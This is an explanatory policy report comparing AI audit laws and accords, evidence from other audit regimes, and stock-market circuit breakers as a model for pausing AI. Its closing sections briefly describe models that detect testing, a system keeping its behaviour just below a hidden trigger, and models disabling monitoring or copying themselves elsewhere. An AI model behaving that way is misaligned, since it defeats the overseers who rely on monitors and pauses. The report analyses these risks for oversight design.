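New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither RAISE nor SB 53 requires annual independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a broader shift from disclosure to verification, although so far only Illinois has made that shift for frontier developers.

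California almost adopted an audit requirement in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### California's recommendations of November 2026

By November 2026, Newsom was himself recommending compulsory outside oversight. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the proposals on 18 November. The state would write baseline safety standards for all AI companies, which would have to undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. The recommendations also include an emergency shutdown power and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

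These rules would go well beyond the Illinois audit. An auditor would measure a company against the state's standards as well as the company's own, so a company could no longer pass by setting itself weak standards. Testing during training could also catch a problem before the company had finished the model and had a strong commercial reason to release it.

The proposal covers "all AI companies", which, taken literally, includes a five-person start-up that builds an app on someone else's model. Continuous outside testing could cost such a company more than it earns, so lawmakers would probably have to scale the duties to a company's size or to the risk its product poses.

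Mandatory audits would also require enough competent auditors. Two recently signed California laws address this. SB 813 establishes a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. In September Governor Newsom issued an executive order telling state agencies to speed up work on both. As the Governor describes them, the laws help create a supply of recognised auditors, while the November recommendations would require companies to use them. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal to license private regulators, was among the experts who advised on the recommendations.

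The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework, or at least to treat it as a minimum that states may exceed.

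### Federal bills and the companies' positions

No federal law requires audits of frontier developers, but members of Congress have begun drafting broader AI legislation. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. Sponsors collect comments on such a draft before introducing a bill, so its terms may still change.

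OpenAI published a federal blueprint on 2 June, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). By mid-September, OpenAI was also backing a federal measure called the FRONTIER Act (Rubio-Licht 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for consistent transparency and accountability rules for frontier labs, and for stronger public institutions "to conduct pre-deployment evaluations and support independent assessments". A company can support such evaluations and still keep the final decision on release, because a government institute could evaluate a model without having the power to delay it. Consistent rules would spare companies from preparing different reports for each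 state, but a weak federal rule that overrode state law could remove Illinois's audit requirement.

Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited by Rubio-Licht. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms under government supervision. Firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and it can expel them, so they take its rules seriously. If membership of an AI body were voluntary, a developer that disliked a test result could leave.

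### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document that sets out four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

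The first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. These controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and companies should also make sure their models do not break into other systems. An internal team then checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

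As written, the accord requires more than the Illinois Act in some respects. Its external auditor must assess whether the controls work, while an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its framework. The accord also makes a board committee responsible for fixing problems, whereas an Illinois company can ignore its auditor's recommendations.

The original document had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company promised that by 31 December 2026 it would form the internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee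 meeting to review compliance.

The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. This could be useful if the auditors comment on the drafts, but auditors who help write the standards may later be reluctant to call them inadequate. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and the public might not see a result for years, if ever.

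The accord is voluntary because neither Congress nor a regulator has made it a legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted in the text that it might eventually make sense to put the measures into law. Trump, who has resisted new AI safety rules, told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

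A company that missed a deadline would risk criticism and the administration's displeasure, but it would not be fined under the accord. From January 2027, the Illinois Act prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A large developer that claimed to have accord controls it lacked could therefore face a penalty.

### The European Union's two routes

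The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems with sensitive uses and for general-purpose models. It classifies a system as high-risk if, for example, an employer uses it to select job applicants or it serves as a safety component in a medical device. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security.

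Article 43 of the Act lets providers carry out this check themselves for most of the listed uses, including hiring, education and credit scoring. Some biometric systems, such as those for facial recognition, need approval from a notified body if the provider has not fully followed recognised technical standards or if no such standards exist. A notified body is an independent assessor that a national authority has designated. AI in a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, goes through that product's approval process, which often involves a notified body too.

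A notified body that assesses a biometric system reviews the provider's quality management and technical documents, and it can examine the training and testing data. After exhausting other reasonable ways to verify the system, it can ask for access to the model, including the weights. If the system fails the assessment, the body refuses a certificate and the provider cannot lawfully put the system on the market. A certificate for one of the listed uses lasts at most four years, and the provider needs a new assessment after a substantial change to the system.

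The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it and reduce serious risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. Meta refused to sign it, but companies that don't sign must still meet the duties and show compliance another way.

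Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. They must give the evaluators adequate access, information and time. They also promise not to store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, which helps keep the test questions secret. They include any available reports from the evaluators in a report to the EU's AI Office.

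A company can skip the external evaluation if the new model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the code's risk assessment. It can also skip the evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not appoint any. In that case, it must treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, companies may have good reason to use this second exception, so the strength of the commitment depends partly on how closely the AI Office examines their searches.

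### Whether an auditor can block a release

The table compares the rules and promises that have definite terms for outside review, along with California's recommendations.

| Regime | Binding? | Who it covers | Criteria | Auditor's access | Who sees the report | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes; audits from 2028 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The company's own framework and the Act's disclosure duties | Materials "reasonably necessary"; no explicit right to test models | Public and state officials, with redactions | Possible fine; no block |
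| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Yes, but neither requires an audit | Similar large frontier developers | No audit criteria | Whatever the company agrees to | No audit report required | No block |
| California's November recommendations | No | All AI companies | Baseline standards set by the state | Testing at all stages; details left to legislation | Left to legislation | Left to legislation |
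| White House Accord | No | Six signatories | Whether the company's internal controls work | Left to each company | The board committee | The committee oversees repairs; no legal block |
| EU assessment by a notified body | Yes, once the duties apply | Some biometric systems and some regulated products | Requirements of the AI Act | Documents and data; the model if necessary | The provider and authorities | No certificate, so no lawful sale |
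| EU self-assessment | Yes, once the duties apply | Most other high-risk uses | Requirements of the AI Act | No outside auditor | Authorities can ask for the documents | The provider must fix the system before sale |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, though the underlying duties bind | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The code's evaluation standards | Adequate access to the model and information | The AI Office | The developer weighs the finding; the evaluator has no veto |

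Only the EU's notified bodies can stop a release by withholding their approval. A frontier model does not need that approval merely because it is powerful. A company can release a general-purpose chatbot in the EU without a certificate, but it may need one for a much simpler facial recognition system.

Under the Code of Practice, a developer agrees to go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. A bad external evaluation should affect that judgement, and the AI Office may question a developer that dismisses one. But the evaluator cannot block the model's release, and the developer makes the first decision itself.

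California's recommendations could lead to a veto over a model's release, depending on how lawmakers write the rules. A law can require independent testing before release without requiring the model to pass. To create a veto, lawmakers would have to specify what counts as failure, who hears an appeal, and whether the model stays off the market during the appeal, since a wrong finding could cost a developer months of sales.

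An Illinois developer could voluntarily give an outside auditor a limited veto by promising in its framework not to release a model until the auditor approves it. The Act requires developers to follow their frameworks, so releasing the model without that approval would be a violation. But the developer would risk only a fine, and it could remove the promise from its framework before the next release.

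## Whether required audits find problems

Illinois developers do not need their first audits until 2028, so the evidence on compulsory audits has to come from other industries. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023, and the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Economists have also run a randomised experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. In all three cases, the audited company normally chose and paid a private auditor.

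### New York City's hiring algorithms

Local Law 144 bars New York City employers from using an automated employment decision tool, such as software that scores job applicants, unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that the auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is the rate at which the tool selects people of one race or gender divided by the rate for the group it selects at the highest rate. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

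The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool without breaking it. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city also largely left auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check whether 391 employers had posted audits and notices for applicants. Only 18 (less than 5%) had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice.

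The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law did not apply to them. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city reads this narrowly, requiring that the tool's output be the only factor, count for more than any other, or overrule the rest. An employer whose recruiters consider a score alongside an applicant's CV can conclude that its tool falls outside the law, and it does not have to tell anyone. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, which is what the researchers mean by "null compliance".

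This discretion may also make the tools look fairer in published audits than they are. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that received a ratio of 0.6 could have stopped using the tool, or decided that the law had never covered it, and published nothing.

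In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints. The department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

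The Illinois Act should have less of this problem because it defines its scope by computing power and revenue. A company can still miscount its computing power, but it cannot avoid the audit by saying that a human made the final decision.

### Auditing the largest online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for a yearly audit, in which the auditor gives a positive, positive with comments, or negative opinion on every obligation that applies. Under the safeguards listed in *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), the auditor cannot have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, cannot charge a fee that depends on the result, and cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

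Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of them, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller specialist, audited Wikipedia.

The auditors found problems. EY found that Facebook and Instagram had left restrictions on users' earnings out of their transparency reports. FTI found that X had not published error rates for its automated moderation. Deloitte found 17 breaches at Booking.com and lacked the evidence to reach a conclusion on 30 other obligations. Outsiders could hardly have learned most of this from the companies' own reports.

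KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports that negative opinions on individual obligations fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second. KPMG itself audits some of the platforms covered. The percentages also depend heavily on how one classifies the opinions. Zornetta's table for the first round, which has a separate category for partial compliance, contains only 39 outright failures, about 3% of the conclusions auditors reached. Booking.com and X account for 26 of them.

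Platforms may have improved between the two rounds, but a platform can also get a better result by changing its auditor. FTI was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on how a platform managed systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms such as the spread of illegal content. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, partly because the European Commission was still investigating it. X then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. X received nine negative opinions in the first round, and KPMG found none on any individual obligation in the second.

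Changing auditors is legal and can protect independence, because a long relationship may make an auditor too friendly. Only two of the 19 services changed auditors, so most did not respond to criticism by looking for a more lenient firm. But most had received much more lenient audits than X. Albert asks whether the system already has "audit capture", in which auditors serve the companies they are supposed to check.

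FTI, the most critical auditor of the first round, also missed an important problem. After reviewing X's internal processes, it concluded that X gave outside researchers the access to public data that the Act requires. The Commission disagreed, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers, as Pingen reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*.

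### What the platform auditors left out

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, mainly objects that auditors skipped some obligations. EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions for Facebook because the Commission was investigating them and might have evidence that EY had not seen. An industry group that includes the big accounting firms had recommended this approach. Holznagel finds no basis for it in the Digital Services Act, and FTI showed that an auditor could reach a conclusion despite an investigation. AliExpress's first auditor found no outright breach and reached no conclusion on 19 obligations because of investigations. The Commission has since fined the company €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

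Auditors also let the platforms interpret the law. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and EY used Meta's own definitions of vague terms. Meta defined "timely" handling of a complaint as within 72 hours, and its penalties for users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content began at seven violations in a year. Publishing these definitions lets outsiders dispute them, but an auditor who accepts them without question is checking whether Meta follows its own rules. The Illinois audit has a similar weakness, since the company writes the safety framework.

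The audits were weakest on algorithms. EY, KPMG and Deloitte said they gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the platforms' algorithmic systems, although the Act requires auditors to have the expertise to examine them. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (*Beyond the Checkbox*, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. They trace this to techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers, which suit systems that change slowly.

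Solarova and colleagues cite a test of TikTok that shows what such techniques can miss. TikTok tells users why it recommends a video. Researchers set up accounts that never commented on anything, but for 34% of the videos TikTok said "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who only compared the explanations with TikTok's documents could have found no problem. Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors create simulated users and observe what the algorithm does.

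In its rules for auditors, reproduced by Lexaris, the Commission calls the audits "one among several sources of information" for regulators. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, reports that the Commission and national regulators searched the first assessments and audits for recurrent risks. As of December 2025, according to Albert, the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may skip obligations under investigation. On 4 December 2026 the Commission began evaluating the whole Act, but its *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* does not list audits among the provisions it plans to examine.

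In the latest round of reports, the auditor FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second time in two years. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument but had no power to make Pornhub change. Scott and Jahangir (2026) also caution in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the reports do not address whether platforms are keeping users safe.

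Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026. OpenAI will therefore soon have to commission one of these audits every year. The auditor will check whether ChatGPT complies with the DSA, which is a different task from testing whether the underlying model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

### The experiment in Gujarat

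In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) directly tested how the same auditors would behave if the companies did not choose them, which the evidence above does not show. Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

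The system worked badly anyway. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were probably making up their readings. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement.

The researchers took all 473 plants subject to the audit rule in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half to a new system for two years. The table compares the old system, the new one and the Illinois rules for AI.

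| | Gujarat, ordinary system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois AI audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| Fee | Negotiated; about 24,000 rupees on average | Flat 45,000 rupees in the first year | Negotiated, but cannot depend on the result |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings | None required |
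| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy | None |

The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Auditors knew there was a 20% chance of a re-check but not when one would happen. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned the highest fee, and the least accurate quarter earned the lowest.

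Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants under the ordinary system. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, a fall of 23 percentage points.

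Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm's work under the two systems, the same firms told the truth more often under the new one, which gave them a reason to. So the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new system, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. This fits how Gujarat's regulator enforced its rules. It could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most from an honest report.

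### When an AI company picks and pays its auditor

An AI company that chooses its own auditor can influence that auditor in much the same way as a factory in Gujarat could. Illinois and the DSA both ban fees that depend on the result, which removes the most direct pressure, but a reputation for leniency can still bring an auditor more work. In Gujarat, certification and a limit on repeat audits did not prevent widespread false reporting, which suggests that AI laws need more than rules about who qualifies as independent.

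The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all together. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes reinforce one another. For example, without re-checks, an auditor could accept the higher fee and still take a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, even an auditor facing re-checks would gain from being known as lenient. A legislature that adopted only a central fund should therefore not expect results like Gujarat's.

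The comparison is weaker here because the risk from an AI model is harder to measure than smoke from a chimney. A second team can measure the same chimney and check that the first reading was roughly right, but no similar reading exists for an AI model's risk. Two honest teams might disagree because one wrote better prompts, or because the company updated the model between their visits. If auditors' pay depended on agreeing with each other, they might all choose the same easy tests, and a team that found something new would lose money.

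Regulators could still order re-checks without linking auditors' pay to them. They could ask the company to keep the audited version of a model, then have a second team repeat part of the audit on it. This would expose invented results and show how much honest auditors disagree, which anyone relying on AI audits needs to know.

Random re-checks are less likely to catch a dishonest auditor who does few audits. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified ten readings, a random 20% re-check would have an 89% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.8^10). If an AI auditor had three clients and falsified all three audits, the chance would be only 49%. Regulators would have to re-check about half of all AI audits to reach 89%. Assigning auditors at random would also be harder, because only a few teams may have the right skills and no conflict of interest with the developer.

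The problem in the DSA platform audits also seems subtler than in Gujarat, where auditors reported false readings. The DSA auditors mostly adopted their clients' definitions and left out hard questions. Paying auditors from a central fund would give them less reason to please clients, but someone would still have to write tougher criteria. Even an honest report changes little if nobody acts on it, and Illinois can only fine a developer, whereas Gujarat could close a factory.

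### Too few auditors, and methods that lag behind

A common objection to compulsory AI audits is that hardly anyone could carry them out. People who understand frontier models well enough can also work for the companies that build them, and anyone who recently did so may have a conflict of interest. Demand for auditors is also growing. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow AI improvement and proposed that evaluators inside the companies verify the slowdown. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that this was an "extremely naive" view of what the job would require.

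All 19 services found an auditor for the first round of DSA audits. However, Zornetta explains that few firms met the law's requirements for expertise and independence, and that many of the accounting firms already had business ties to the platforms. These firms knew how to run a large audit, but they declined to give an opinion on the algorithms. If lawmakers require AI audits before enough specialists exist, they may receive every required report with the hardest parts missing.

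The shortage is more serious the more companies a law covers. Suppose a thorough audit takes ten specialists a full year. Auditing the six companies that signed the White House Accord would take 60 people, which seems achievable, but auditing 600 would take 6,000. The objection is therefore much stronger against California's proposal to test all AI companies than against the Illinois Act.

The complaint about methods is harder to answer. More staff will not help if nobody knows how to test a model that can detect when it is being tested, and auditors may need months to develop a test for a capability that the next model has already surpassed. Auditors can still check whether a company ran the tests it promised, who had access to the weights and whether anyone read the alerts, but they cannot be as confident about what a model might do.

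Accreditation is the most common proposal for addressing the shortage of competent auditors. It could help companies and regulators find competent auditors and give specialists a reason to train. But it would shrink the supply at first, because some existing firms would not qualify. Certification did not ensure reliable audits in Gujarat, so an accrediting body should repeat some of the auditors' work rather than relying only on qualifications and paperwork.

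Public evaluators don't need to please a client. The Commission found a breach at X that a private auditor had missed, but only about two years after opening its investigation. Public bodies can also be weak, as New York City's department showed. Even a small public team could re-check a sample of private audits, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

Pooled funding comes closest to what the experiment tested, and a stable fund could also pay for training and test development between audits. But an independent body would also have to assign the auditors, because auditors chosen by the companies they audit would still have much of their incentive to be lenient, even if the fund paid them.

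Embedding auditors makes better use of scarce experts, because they do not have to relearn a company's systems for every audit. But embedded auditors risk capture. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Better incentives did make the audit firms that worked under both systems in Gujarat more honest, which gives some reason for optimism. However, those firms visited their plants for only about a day at a time, so an embedded team would probably also need regular rotation, pay from outside the company and re-checks by people who do not work alongside its staff.

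## When a circuit breaker should trip

An audit describes a system as it was during the weeks or months of the review. A circuit breaker has to work within minutes of something going wrong, so its designer must choose the trigger in advance. A trigger that is too sensitive keeps stopping useful systems needlessly, while one that is too strict may not act until the damage is done. Stock exchanges have struggled with this choice since the 1980s, and most proposals for AI breakers borrow from them.

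### How stock exchanges halt trading

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 22.6%. US exchanges responded with the first market-wide circuit breakers, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved in 1988. Circuit breakers pause trading, which gives traders time to take in the news and replaces the disorderly stoppages that occur when a market runs out of buyers.

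The current rules use the S&P 500, a broader index, and measure its fall from the previous day's close. *Stock market circuit breakers*, an official guide for investors, gives the thresholds.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% (Level 2) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% (Level 3) | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

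These numbers took more than 20 years of trial and error to reach, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021). The original breakers were set in Dow points, the first at 250 points, or about 12%. Exchanges had raised it to 350 points by October 1997, when a breaker tripped for the first time. But the market had grown so much that 350 points was now a fall of only 4.5%, which had happened on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed after half an hour, the Dow kept falling, and the second breaker closed the market for the day at a loss of about 7%.

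The exchanges then switched to percentage thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes without tripping a circuit breaker. Regulators approved the present, lower thresholds two years later.

AI companies could easily repeat the 1997 mistake of using a fixed threshold. Suppose a developer normally gets 300 alerts a day from its monitors and pauses its service whenever there are 500. If its number of users doubles, 600 alerts a day become normal and the breaker trips every day.

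In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the 7% breaker tripped four times in ten days, once a second after the market opened. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. More than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading on time, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which trades futures on the same index, still relied on a manual process. It stopped trading about a minute late, after hearing of the halt on a conference call, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays.

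The group consisted of exchanges and their industry advisers, so it was partly judging its own work. Independent evidence is more mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices became more volatile immediately after the market reopened, but that trading volume rose and buyers returned to the stocks that had fallen hardest. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, MIT finance professor Hui Chen said that the market showed no obvious signs of dysfunction before the halts and would probably have been fine without them.

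### China's four-day breaker

China introduced its own breaker on 1 January 2016, after its stock market crashed the previous summer. A move of 5% in the CSI 300 index, up or down, would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% would close the market for the day.

*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports that the index hit the 5% trigger at 1:12 p.m. on 4 January, the first trading day of the year. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 the index had hit 7%. The paper also reports that on 7 January the market reached the first trigger at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Its spokesman said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump, but its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according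 to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

The thresholds were too low for such a volatile market. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, points out that the breaker would have suspended trading 20 times the previous summer. The thresholds were also too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day, compared with 13 in the United States.

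Other things had changed besides the breaker. BOFIT partly blames the approaching end of a six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders, and mentions a weak survey of manufacturers. But Jian and colleagues see no major economic news in those four days and consider the breaker the most important difference from the calm weeks before. With so few trading days, it is hard to separate the breaker's effect from that of the expiring ban.

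### Whether a breaker can cause the halt

An investor who expects trading to stop may sell early to avoid being stuck with falling shares. If many investors do this, they push the price down to the trigger and cause the halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Jian and colleagues used second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures to test whether a circuit breaker makes its own tripping more likely. As the index approached a trigger, neither the chance of a further fall nor ordinary volatility increased. Sudden price jumps did become more likely, which raised the chance that the breaker would trip. More traders wanted to deal immediately, but the supply of offers did not grow to match. They found no such link between jumps and distance from the trigger level in a period before the breaker existed.

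*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in the United States. In their model, investors want a lower price for shares they may be unable to sell during a halt, so prices fall faster as a halt approaches. Trading in American index futures from 2013 to 2020 fitted the model. Volatility and trading activity rose near the trigger, and volatility rose faster as the market got closer to it.

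*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found the opposite of a magnet effect in European shares. Trading slowed as prices neared the trigger, whether or not traders knew where it was. The MWCB Working Group also rejects the magnet effect for the 7% and 13% triggers, arguing that the index fell further after each halt in March 2020 but never reached 13%. This is weak evidence, because a magnet effect could make a halt more likely without making it certain.

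*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 empirical studies, of which 21 found the effect and 12 did not. Most examined limits on single securities because market-wide halts are rare. Sifat and Mohamad consider the academic consensus far from conclusive.

Regulators can guard against the effect even if they are unsure how common it is. Chen recommends wider thresholds in markets that are naturally volatile, and triggers that respond to disorderly trading as well as falling prices. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a trigger based on volatility instead of price reduces the effect.

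Something similar could happen with AI agents that trade with one another. Agents that had to finish a task before a pause might speed up as the trigger approached. A system working against its operators would instead have an incentive to keep its behaviour just below the trigger. Hiding the exact threshold might help with both problems, but officials and auditors would still need to know it.

### What exchanges have and AI lacks

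Stock exchanges base market-wide trading halts on one number that everyone accepts, the S&P 500. An index company recalculates it every second, and the exchanges' data system compares it with three thresholds. AI has no equivalent measure of danger. A developer can count blocked requests, attempts to get around a restriction, or unusual data transfers, but each measures something different. The developer also usually collects the figures itself, so it could choose a flattering one.

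American exchanges can all halt trading at the same time, and their data systems test the circuit breakers four times a year. An AI model, however, may run on computers belonging to its developer and several cloud companies at once, and if it is open-weight, on those of anyone who has downloaded it. A circuit breaker at the developer would not affect copies running elsewhere.

Stock exchanges also have a set way to restart trading. After 15 minutes they hold an auction to set a new price, and the pause may help by giving investors time to think. But pausing an AI model doesn't fix a dangerous fault in it. The pause is useful only if someone investigates in the meantime, and nobody can set the length of an investigation in advance.

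AI companies also have little experience from which to set a threshold. Market falls of 7% within a day had occurred only 16 times since 1962, but exchanges could judge what was normal from decades of daily prices. Few comparable records exist for AI, and developers hold most of them.

### Harm, loss of control, security breaches and near misses

Harm to people or property is the easiest trigger to justify, because outsiders can see it. It is also the latest trigger, so a pause can only prevent further harm.

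Loss-of-control behaviour, such as a model disabling its monitoring or copying itself to another computer, can appear before any harm occurs. It is harder to interpret than actual harm, since an agent may bypass a restriction simply because someone configured it badly. A security breach may be easier to confirm, but pausing the service does not recover stolen model weights, so a breaker against theft should trip while a suspicious transfer is still under way. Near misses, where intervention or luck prevents harm, can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone, but a company can use them as triggers only if it records events that caused no damage.

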